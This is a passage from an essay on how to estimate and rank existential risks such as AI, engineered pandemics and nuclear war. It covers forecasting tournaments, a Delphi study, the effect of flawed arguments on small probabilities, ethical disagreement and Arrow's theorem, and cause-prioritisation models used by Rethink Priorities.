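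Historical records can also mislead. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth in any year. The chance of no hit in a hundred years is then about 67%, so a century of records will probably suggest that the danger is zero. Counting near misses helps correct this. But no record can include an event that would have killed everyone who might have recorded it.

Large scientific models, such as those that climate researchers use, get the best ratings in the table. But most weren't designed to model catastrophes, so the worst outcomes appear as outliers, and experts disagree about whether to take an outlier seriously or treat it as a failure of the model.

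About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Beard and his co-authors don't object to expert opinion in itself, which other sciences use successfully, but they found that few of the people giving estimates had checked their calibration, even though a few hours of training is usually enough. A famous name also makes an estimate more popular with journalists and policymakers without making it more accurate.

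Surveying many experts reduces the effect of individual quirks, but the combined results may be inconsistent. In an invented example, three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25% risk of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

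One proposal is for researchers to make much more use of structured discussion. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Talking to experts can also change what they are willing to estimate. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked what made disease fundamentally different, and had them describe the properties such a disease would need. Afterwards only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health services would always respond well enough.

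No method did well on everything. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), who had earlier compared several methods, proposed giving a panel of experts the results of all of them before asking for an overall judgment. Beard and his co-authors feared that this would blend different perspectives and lose what each had to offer. They preferred to let researchers choose the method that suits their problem. That is a good policy for pluralism about inquiry, but a funder who receives four different probabilities for the same risk still needs a way to combine them.

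### Baum's reply

Seth Baum of GCRI replied the same year. His paper, which GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarizes, begins with severity. The probability of an existential catastrophe from some event is a product:

probability of existential catastrophe = (probability of the event) × (probability that the harm passes the threshold, if the event happens)

The choice of threshold makes a large difference. Suppose nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century, and that such a war would have a 10% chance of causing civilization to collapse and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The risk is 1% if the threshold is collapse, which Beard and his co-authors used, and 0.01% if it is extinction. A ranking that takes its nuclear estimate from one study and its AI estimate from another may therefore be comparing two different kinds of disaster. The chance that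 a war would lead to collapse or extinction is also much harder to study than the chance of war, because it depends on how well the survivors cope. Another possible threshold is a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but nobody knows how much destruction that would take.

Baum also noticed that the methods rated well on rigor, uncertainty and utility tend to be hard to use, while the easy methods give poor results. The table supports him except on weighted averages of opinion, which are hard to use and also rate poorly. His finding is awkward for pluralists, who tend to want more methods from more places. If funders spread the same money over many small teams, most will be able to afford only the weaker methods. Better probabilities may require a few large, expensive projects, though these needn't all study the same risk.

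His last argument was that people can often do without the numbers. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and many decision-makers care less about a probability than about what they learn from the analysis behind it. GCRI therefore advises analysts to think about how people would use their figures before producing them. His argument helps a government that can adopt a safety measure without giving anything up, but not a foundation choosing between pandemics and AI, because every grant has the downside that the money could have gone elsewhere.

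In a rejoinder, the three authors accepted the trade-off but thought researchers could easily improve on both sides of it. Their original paper had pointed out, for example, that an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improves people's forecasts, and that researchers could copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change by stating how likely an outcome is separately from how confident they are in that judgment. In the rejoinder, they also warned that a term such as "existential catastrophe" can contain a value judgment, and that how suitable a probability claim is depends on its context.

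### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculation can be careful and still rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. X can happen in two ways, either with the argument sound or with the argument flawed, so its probability is the sum of the two:

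P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw at another one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. The same problem applies to a report that concludes a catastrophe is impossible, since it shows only that P(X | A) is zero.

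One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without anyone retracting it. They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it.
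- **Model:** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of lithium-7.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

Their main example is from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State began operating, physicists estimated the chance that it would destroy the planet by creating "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk it calculated. The argument did have a gap, because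 it took the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety. Even if such disasters were common, anyone left to look at the evidence would find that their own planet had survived. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the gap and repaired the argument.

Checking with a second method can help greatly. Suppose a second argument also gives a risk of one in a billion, has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and shares no assumptions with the first. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is still one in a thousand, this possibility adds one in a billion to the risk. The total is two in a billion, instead of the one in a million with the first argument alone.

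The benefit depends on the arguments failing independently. If both rely on a common assumption with a one in ten thousand chance of being false, the total rises again to about one in ten million. This benefit is one of the strongest justifications for methodological pluralism, and the need for independence provides a test of it. Ten teams that use different techniques but all trust the same survey or theory have checked much less than they seem to have, and possibly less than two teams with unrelated starting points.

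A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the more powerful machine near Geneva, was better in this respect because each of its arguments addressed the possibility that the one before was wrong. It argued first that any black hole the machine made would evaporate quickly. If that was wrong, current physics suggested that a lasting black hole would keep its electric charge, and the fact that cosmic rays have done no harm would then be good evidence of safety. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and his co-authors approved of this structure but still wanted an interdisciplinary group to examine how likely the whole case was to be flawed. They also recommended setting a "red team" arguing that there is a danger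 against a "blue team" trying to assess it objectively.

Doubt about a very small probability estimate mostly raises it, because almost any other value would be higher. For the same reason, doubt mostly lowers a very high estimate. The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. If there is a 90% chance that the paper's reasoning is wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that it is right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

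This mainly affects the bottom of the ranking. If two hazards have calculated risks of one in a billion and one in a hundred million, the doubts from the example above raise both to about one in a million, and the tenfold gap between them shrinks to less than 1%. Risks near the top change less. Suppose an estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war has a 5% chance of resting on a bad argument, and that the risk is 5% if it does. The overall figure is then about 0.35%. Suppose also that an estimate of 10% for AI has a 50% chance of resting on a bad argument, and that the risk is only 0.1% if it does. That figure falls to about 5%. AI still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from a hundredfold to about fifteenfold.

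Ord would probably say that his published estimates already allow for his own mistakes, since they are overall judgments and don't come from a single calculation. Correcting them again would count the same doubt twice. But readers can't tell from an overall judgment how much doubt he included.

### Ranking with ranges

An analyst who is unsure of a risk's probability can give a range instead of a single figure. In a hypothetical example, the chance of catastrophe is 1–10% for risk A, 0.1–2% for risk B and 0.001–0.05% for risk C. If the catastrophes would be equally bad, a cautious rule ranks one risk above another only when the bottom of its range is higher than the top of the other's.

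| Comparison | Lowest value of the first | Highest value of the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1% | 0.05% | A ranks above C |
| B and C | 0.1% | 0.05% | B ranks above C |
| A and B | 1% | 2% | unranked |

The result is a partial ranking. It gives a funder reason to worry more about A and B than about C, though C may still deserve money if it is much cheaper to reduce. To choose between A and B, the funder needs better evidence or another criterion.

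By the same rule, Ord's ranking of AI above nuclear war holds as long as each estimate is off by less than a factor of ten. His ranking of engineered pandemics above nuclear war holds up to a factor of nearly six. If errors as large as those in the influenza dispute are normal in this field, the estimates don't support any ranking of these three risks.

People who favor concentration can object that the cautious rule discards information. A and B overlap only between 1% and 2%. If every value within each range is equally likely and the two are independent, A is the larger risk about 97% of the time, and a funder would be foolish to ignore those odds. Under deep uncertainty, though, analysts may know only the ends of each range and have no grounds for assuming that the values are equally likely or follow any other distribution.

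Ranges can also make two risks look harder to compare than they are. Suppose nobody knows how well survivors would rebuild after a disaster, but risk A would be five times as large as risk B however well they did. Each risk then has a wide range, and the two may overlap, even though A is always larger. Comparing the risks directly can therefore show which is larger when separate estimates can't, provided the uncertainty comes from something they share.

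*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) distinguishes incomplete knowledge, which an interval can represent, from ignorance, where the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown and nobody can give a meaningful range. Ord puts unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30, but this category is close to pure ignorance. A range wide enough to reflect that might overlap with every other row in his table, so the category could not be ranked.

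### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Perhaps well-chosen people can agree on probabilities that are hard to calculate. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 people. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions.

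Over four stages, the participants gave probabilities, explained them and argued with one another. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was for the specialists to contribute their knowledge and the superforecasters their skill, and for the two groups to converge on good predictions.

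They did not converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run, and that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The institute's full report of 2023 gives these medians for the period up to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

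| Danger | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 20% | 9% |

Experts and superforecasters both rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. The experts' probability is about eight times as high, but each group considers AI a little over five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity. Experts rank engineered pathogens second, while superforecasters rank nuclear war second. For catastrophes short of extinction, the groups also disagree about the top risk, with experts choosing AI and superforecasters choosing nuclear war. The two groups therefore agree on part of the ranking, and which part depends on how severe a disaster must be to count.

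The level of risk matters most when comparing existential risk with other causes, such as global poverty. The ratios matter more for dividing money among the risks, and the tournament's ratios imply far more spending on nuclear war than Ord's. If spending is proportional to the size of each risk, as in the earlier model of diminishing returns, Ord's figures for these three dangers give nuclear war about 1% of the money. The tournament's extinction medians would give it about 12% using the experts' figures and about 16% using the superforecasters'. AI would still get the largest share, about two thirds with the experts' figures and four fifths with the superforecasters'.

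These ratios need some caution. A group's median isn't the opinion of any one member, and a person near the median on AI may have been far from it on nuclear war. Different experts also assessed each danger, so their ranking partly reflects how worried AI researchers are compared with nuclear specialists. The organizers also could never reward a correct forecast of extinction. Beard and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in prediction markets, where questions about human extinction depend on people answering in good faith.

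The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their records give no general reason to trust one group over the other.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored much higher on several standard tests than participants had predicted, and the superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, reports that superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI reached in 2025.

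This is some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate for AI, at least for those whose low estimates depended on slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because someone can foresee that machines will soon solve hard mathematics and still be wrong about whether they will kill everyone. Beard and his co-authors warned in 2020 that there is no obvious way to tell how skill at short-term predictions relates to skill at long-term ones, and that superforecasters' advantage shrank a lot on questions more than a year ahead.

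### Disagreement about risks from AI

Beard and his co-authors had singled out AI as a subject where researchers should replace loose surveys with structured discussion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run in late 2025. The study covers 24 kinds of risk, all from AI, so it can't be used to rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war. But it shows how much a careful procedure can achieve with risks that are hard to measure.

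The experts rated how severe the harm from each risk would be by 2030 if organizations and governments continued their present practices. The worst level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk from AI | Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
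|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals overlap for every pair, so the cautious rule would leave all five unranked. The intervals describe only how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual experts differed more widely. When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, no risk was chosen by more than 27% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by concentration of power. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by these choices but twentieth by severity.

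Saeri and colleagues did find some consensus when experts rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the group-risk pairs where the typical answer was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Structured discussion may produce a similar partial ranking elsewhere, with agreement at the extremes but not in the middle.

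The order may also depend on what the experts assume companies and governments will do. In a second scenario, where both took practical and cost-effective precautions, the experts expected less severe harm from every risk. The chance of catastrophic harm from competition fell from 17% to 7%. The chance of catastrophic environmental harm, which is not among the five risks in the table, was 12% in this scenario, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. A funder who expects such precautions may therefore rank some of these risks differently from one who doesn't.

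These percentages are far higher than those in the tournament, largely because the threshold is lower. A million deaths, about 1/800 of a tenth of humanity, would count, and so would a loss of $100 billion without any deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophic harm may not be equally bad. Two experts could give the same rating when one is thinking of a financial loss and the other of permanent authoritarian rule.

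In the study, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of 10% or more. According to the study, these estimates shouldn't be combined to conclude that some catastrophe is almost certain, because the risks are likely to be correlated and their joint probability was not estimated.

### Risks that interact

Combining risks is hard even when they are independent. Suppose two dangers each have a 50% chance of destroying humanity. We survive only if we escape both, which has a 25% chance, so the total risk is 75%. Removing either danger leaves the other at 50%, which lowers the total risk by only 25 percentage points. These two reductions add up to 50 points, but removing both dangers would lower the risk by 75. The other 25 points come from cases in which both dangers would have struck, so removing only one would not have prevented the disaster.

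Overlap is barely a problem for smaller independent risks. Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics overlap by only about a third of a percentage point, so people who rank risks by scale can reasonably ignore the overlap and score each risk separately.

Risks are harder to rank when one makes another more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of war between great powers, and an engineered pandemic has a 5% chance of ending humanity if the war happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't, or 1.8% overall. Suppose also that the overall chance of the war ending humanity directly is 0.1%. A list of direct causes would put pandemics at 1.8% and war at 0.1%. But preventing the war would remove its direct risk and lower the pandemic risk to 1%, reducing the total risk by about 0.9 percentage points, nine times the figure listed for war.

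Ord deals with this by separating direct risks, which could themselves cause an existential catastrophe, from risk factors, which make one more likely. In his terms, the war is mostly a risk factor, so it would rank below the direct risks.

Cremer and Kemp object that nobody understands human society or the Earth system well enough to make "such neat, surgical distinctions". Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, and demographers get population growth wrong even though they know all the main variables. Cremer and Kemp accept that some things are predictable, and cite the historian Walter Scheidel's evidence that inequality within countries grows until a plague, revolution, mass war or state collapse reduces it. But they see no need to split dangers into two classes to study such trends.

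The objection is convincing as a case against the labels. In the example, calling the war a risk factor and putting it second would hide half of the solution to the pandemic problem. A funder loses nothing by dropping the label and asking how much each project would lower the total risk. But the ignorance Cremer and Kemp describe makes that question hard to answer too. If we can't tell whether climate change would merely weaken civilization or help to end it, we also can't tell how much an emissions cut would lower the total risk. Their argument widens the range of estimates for indirect dangers without showing that these dangers belong near the top of the ranking.

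Two of the methods in the first table suit this problem. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backward through the combinations of failures that could produce it, and researchers have used it for nuclear war and AI. A Bayesian network also allows one failure to make another more likely, so it can represent a war that raises several risks at once. An analyst could remove the war from the network and see how far the total risk falls. When Beard and colleagues wrote in 2020, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. The analyst must supply a probability for every link, and when evidence is sparse, the answer can depend heavily on the analyst's priors.

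## Does the order of the risks change when the values change?

People who disagree about what makes a catastrophe bad could still rank the risks differently even if they had better probabilities. If most ethical views produce the same ranking, the field could welcome all of those views and still give funders one ranking. Otherwise, the meaning of "scale" depends on the ethical view, and anyone who ranks risks by scale has already chosen one.

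### Two invented risks

Suppose risk A has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and risk B has a 10% chance of killing 1 billion, after which the survivors recover.

| What counts | Risk A | Risk B | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 80 million expected | 100 million expected | B |
| Deaths and lost future lives | 100 trillion expected | 100 million expected | A |
| Harm to the worst-off | depends on whether people who never live count | depends on who dies and how survivors live | often B |
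| Harm to ecosystems | depends on the cause and on what people would do if they survived | depends on the cause | open |

The second row uses Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, which makes A a million times larger than B. A would exceed B with far fewer future lives. The two risks are equal if extinction would prevent 2 billion future lives, because 1% of 10 billion (the 8 billion people alive now plus those 2 billion) is the same as 10% of 1 billion. At roughly 130 million births a year, 2 billion people are born in about fifteen years. With 10^16 future lives, A is larger even if a future life counts for only a millionth of a present one.

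A less hopeful view of the future shrinks A's lead without removing it. In her talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) repeats a point from Toby Ord and David Thorstad that preventing one catastrophe gains humanity less time if it still faces many other dangers. If every century carries a one in six chance of extinction, humanity can expect about five more centuries, or some 50 billion more births at 10 billion a century. A's expected loss is then 580 million lives, nearly six times B's.

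The assumption that B's survivors recover matters more. If they have a 10% chance of never recovering, and failing to recover would destroy as much of the future as extinction, B also carries a 1% chance of losing the future. If the chance of never recovering is above 10%, B is the larger risk whether or not future generations count. Two people with different values could then agree on the order. If the chance is lower, their disagreement is partly about how well societies rebuild.

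Even people who care about the future may doubt that extinction is so much worse. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. Suppose a surviving humanity has a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of an equally bad one. On average, survival is well worth having. But someone cautious enough to give the bad outcome ten times the weight would score survival at 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and would then have no reason to put A first for the sake of the future.

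Someone who gives priority to the worst-off needs to know whom B would kill. Suppose each death among the poorest billion counts five times as much as any other. If B would kill exactly those people, its weighted expected loss is 500 million, against 120 million for A. If B would kill at random, the ratio of its loss to A's stays at 100 to 80. The lives of B's survivors matter too, because many of them might go hungry for decades, whereas extinction would leave nobody to go hungry. But someone who thinks that those who never get to live are the worst-off would put A first, and no further fact about the two risks can show whether that is the right way to count.

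An ecocentrist needs to know what causes the deaths. A pathogen that infects only humans would leave forests and oceans intact, while a war whose smoke blocked the sunlight would damage them badly. The ecocentrist also needs to predict what people would do to nature if they survived. Owe, who hopes humanity will carry ecosystems into space, has reason to put A first, but an ecocentrist concerned only with the Earth may not.

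### The pairs on which every view agrees

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a way to rank options, often called the intersection approach, that doesn't require choosing between standards. One option ranks above another if every accepted standard places it at least as high and at least one places it higher. All other pairs stay unranked. The cautious rule for probability ranges works similarly, but in Sen's approach the disagreement comes from values.

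To see how this works with more than two risks, suppose A is a pathogen that infects only humans and B is a war that darkens the sky. Risk C is a volcanic eruption with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people and damaging nature in the same way as B, but less. Risk D is a second human-only pathogen, with a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, which brings the number of pairs to six.

| View admitted | Its order, largest risk first | Pairs on which all views so far agree |
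|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | B, A, D, C | 6 |
| Future generations as well | A, D, B, C | 4 |
| Earth's ecosystems, which do better without people | B, C, D, A | 1 |

Adding another view can remove pairs from the ranking that all the views share, but it can never add any. After the third view is added, the only pair left is B above C. Further views won't remove that pair, because B is more likely than C and does more damage of every kind.

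How much agreement is lost depends more on which views are admitted than on how many. If Owe's ecocentrism replaces the third view, its order is A, D, B, C, and all four agreed pairs remain. A field that left out pro-catastrophe views, which GCRI's leaders reject, would keep A above D, because everyone who thinks extinction is bad, for whatever reason, should fear the more probable of two otherwise identical extinctions.

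Value pluralism therefore makes it only slightly harder to rank risks that would kill everyone in similar ways, but much harder for a funder to compare an extinction risk with a likelier disaster that people would survive.

### Combining the orders into one

A funder with money to spend may want a complete ranking instead of a list of agreed pairs. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn several orderings into one complete and consistent ranking while meeting four modest conditions. For ethical views and risks, the conditions are:

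- The rule works whatever order each view puts the risks in.
- If every view ranks one risk above another, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of any two risks depends only on how the views order those two.
- No single view decides every pair.

Majority voting can produce a circular ranking, as it did in the moral parliament with three equal theories. A points system avoids circles but breaks the third condition. In an invented example, five views rank risks X, Y and Z, giving two points for first place and one for second. Three views rank them X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins with seven points to X's six. If the funder drops Z from the list, X wins by three points to two, although every view still ranks X and Y in the same order as before and none had put Z first.

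This is a practical problem for existential risk, because there is no natural way to divide the dangers into separate entries. Ord's category of other human-made risks combines at least five dangers. Under a points system, listing them separately could change whether AI ranks above nuclear war.

The philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to scientific criteria in 2011. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by several standards, including accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that no formula for combining them is uniquely correct. Okasha treated each standard as a voter. If the standards only rank theories, Arrow's theorem implies that no formula for combining them is acceptable, a stronger conclusion than Kuhn's. Pluralists face the same difficulty when they judge risks by several criteria, such as how widely a risk would do harm and how soon it might arrive.

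Sen and Okasha both saw that the problem can be avoided by using more information than the rankings alone. We need to know how much worse one risk is than another under each view. These differences must also be comparable across views, so that a large loss under one can outweigh a small loss under another. A funder who accepts such comparisons can add up weighted scores, as expected choiceworthiness requires.

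The comparisons can be rough. Suppose a funder doesn't know how much a future life should count but is sure it's between a thousandth as much as a present life and equally as much. With 10^16 future lives, A is far larger than B across that whole range, so the funder can rank them without choosing a figure. Sen showed that partial comparability of this kind can settle some pairs that the views alone leave open. It won't persuade someone who gives future lives no weight, but it reduces the dispute over A and B mostly to whether future lives count at all.

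### What people think about extinction

How much ethical views disagree in practice depends partly on what people actually value. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested people's values using a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

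Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Schubert and his co-authors counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The experiment included 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Each participant saw one of several versions. In some, the victims were zebras, or the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. Others reminded participants that survivors could have a long future, or told them that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

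| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Every increase from the public's unprompted answers was statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what follows. They also found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggested that people might move closer to Parfit's view if they thought more carefully.

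That is one reasonable interpretation, but half of the British participants and most of the Americans remained unconvinced after the reminder. Large majorities were convinced only when they were promised a wonderful future, which nobody can guarantee in reality. Some of the apparent disagreement about values may therefore be about how good the future will be. In the first of their studies, Americans who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse.

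The gap between the public and people who work to reduce existential risk is still striking, though only 28 people in the second group answered the unprompted question about the two differences. Cremer and Kemp think that theory in the field should take account of such studies, and that experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's intuitions. They also note that the answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the question.

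The answers don't show how people would order risks A and B. Suppose the badness of a catastrophe short of extinction is proportional to the number of deaths. Then someone finds extinction uniquely bad only if they think it is more than 1.6 times as bad as 8 billion deaths would be on that scale. But A overtakes B once extinction is 1.25 times as bad. Everyone who finds extinction uniquely bad should therefore put A first, and so should some of the majority who don't.

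In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how much society should prioritize them. Extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about extinction's rank than about any other issue's.

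In a separate sample of Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority". They judged that statement by itself and didn't have to rank extinction risk against other problems. People can sincerely call a risk the top priority and then rank five other problems above it when they see a list.

Coleman and colleagues also asked people how likely human extinction this century would have to be before it deserved top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of its actual likelihood were 5% and 15%. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not significantly change the priority they gave extinction relative to other issues. In another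 experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change participants' priorities either.

So people may not be multiplying probability by loss when they set priorities, which makes it risky to infer their ranking of particular dangers from their views on extinction. Coleman and his co-authors mostly asked about extinction in general. They recommend that future studies compare extinction with catastrophes that humanity would survive, which is the comparison that A and B require.

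### Changing the weights in a model

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies how to compare charitable causes, has built models that let users change the weights and see how the results change. Its 2023 cross-cause model compared work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the years of healthy life gained per $1,000. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the program drew 150,000 random combinations of plausible values.

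When the researchers allowed for a very long future, existential risk work had by far the highest expected value, but the estimate switched between positive and negative between runs and took billions of samples to stabilize. The result depended mostly on how long humanity's successors survive and how fast they spread through space. The value of each life made little difference. Unknown connections between the inputs could also reverse the result. For example, if the projects most likely to backfire were also most likely to do so in futures with rapid space settlement, existential risk work could be very harmful on average.

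Clatterbuck, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, described how much such assumptions can change the answer. One of her colleagues combined several forecasts of future risk with several forecasts of growth. If humanity is passing through a short dangerous period and growth is then very fast, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be with constant risk and constant value per year. Another colleague, who looked only at the next three generations, found that projects that cut extinction risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars were about as good as distributing malaria nets, while more effective projects were 10 to 50 times better.

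These multipliers greatly affect how extinction risk compares with malaria, or A with B, because they increase only the loss from extinction. They don't change the order of two extinction risks that would destroy the same future, because they increase both losses by the same factor.

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool also changes the ethical views. The researchers gave each worldview a set of weights, such as how much future people or animals matter, and scored 19 hypothetical projects by those weights. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to win safety laws. When the researchers made its potential benefits ten times larger, many more worldviews strongly favored it, and it did well under both expected choiceworthiness and a bargaining procedure. It still did poorly under approval voting, where a project needs broad support. Its score didn't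 change under worldviews that count only people alive today, however valuable the future became.

The researchers also simulated a parliament based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about two thirds of whom were utilitarians. The parliament had nine projects to choose from, including one on AI and one on pandemics. Expected choiceworthiness gave the money to AI and shrimp welfare, ranked-choice voting favored shrimp welfare, and three other procedures spread the money widely. The same values thus led to quite different priorities depending on how they were combined. But the tool isn't independent evidence for any particular order, because the researchers chose the default size of each project's benefits partly so that the worldviews' rankings would look sensible.

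A newer model guides real donations. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities set out how its Cross-Cause Fund would divide money among eight charitable funds, including separate ones for AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. The model scores a fund under each worldview by adding up its effects over six periods:

score = sum over all periods of (impact in the period) × (weight of the period)

The last period begins 500 years from now. A reader asked whether the results were very sensitive to giving that period any weight at all, and a Rethink Priorities staff member confirmed that they can be. Giving later periods full weight puts most of the value of preventing an existential catastrophe in the far future, so even a modest weight there produces very large scores. Using 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight, limits the effect on the final split.

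Beliefs about AI also affect the scores for other risks. If a worldview includes a 20% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, the model takes 20% off the scores of funds that don't work on AI risk, because such a catastrophe might wipe out the good they do. A 20% cut is too small to reverse a tenfold gap between AI and nuclear war, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

A single worldview can also produce a spending order quite unlike Ord's ranking by size. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass*, the model divides $100 million under one worldview in steps of $10 million, giving $60 million to the biosecurity fund, $40 million to the nuclear fund and nothing to AI. The split depends on how much good the next dollar would do in each fund, so AI could still be the largest risk.

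According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, cost-effectiveness matters no more for dividing donations than beliefs about the moral weight of animals, attitudes to risk and doubts about whether anyone can foresee long-run effects. This claim is most convincing for choices between whole causes. A donor's view of how much a chicken's suffering counts can decide whether they fund farm animal welfare or biosecurity, but it has little bearing on the choice between biosecurity and arms control.

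### Which real pairs hold

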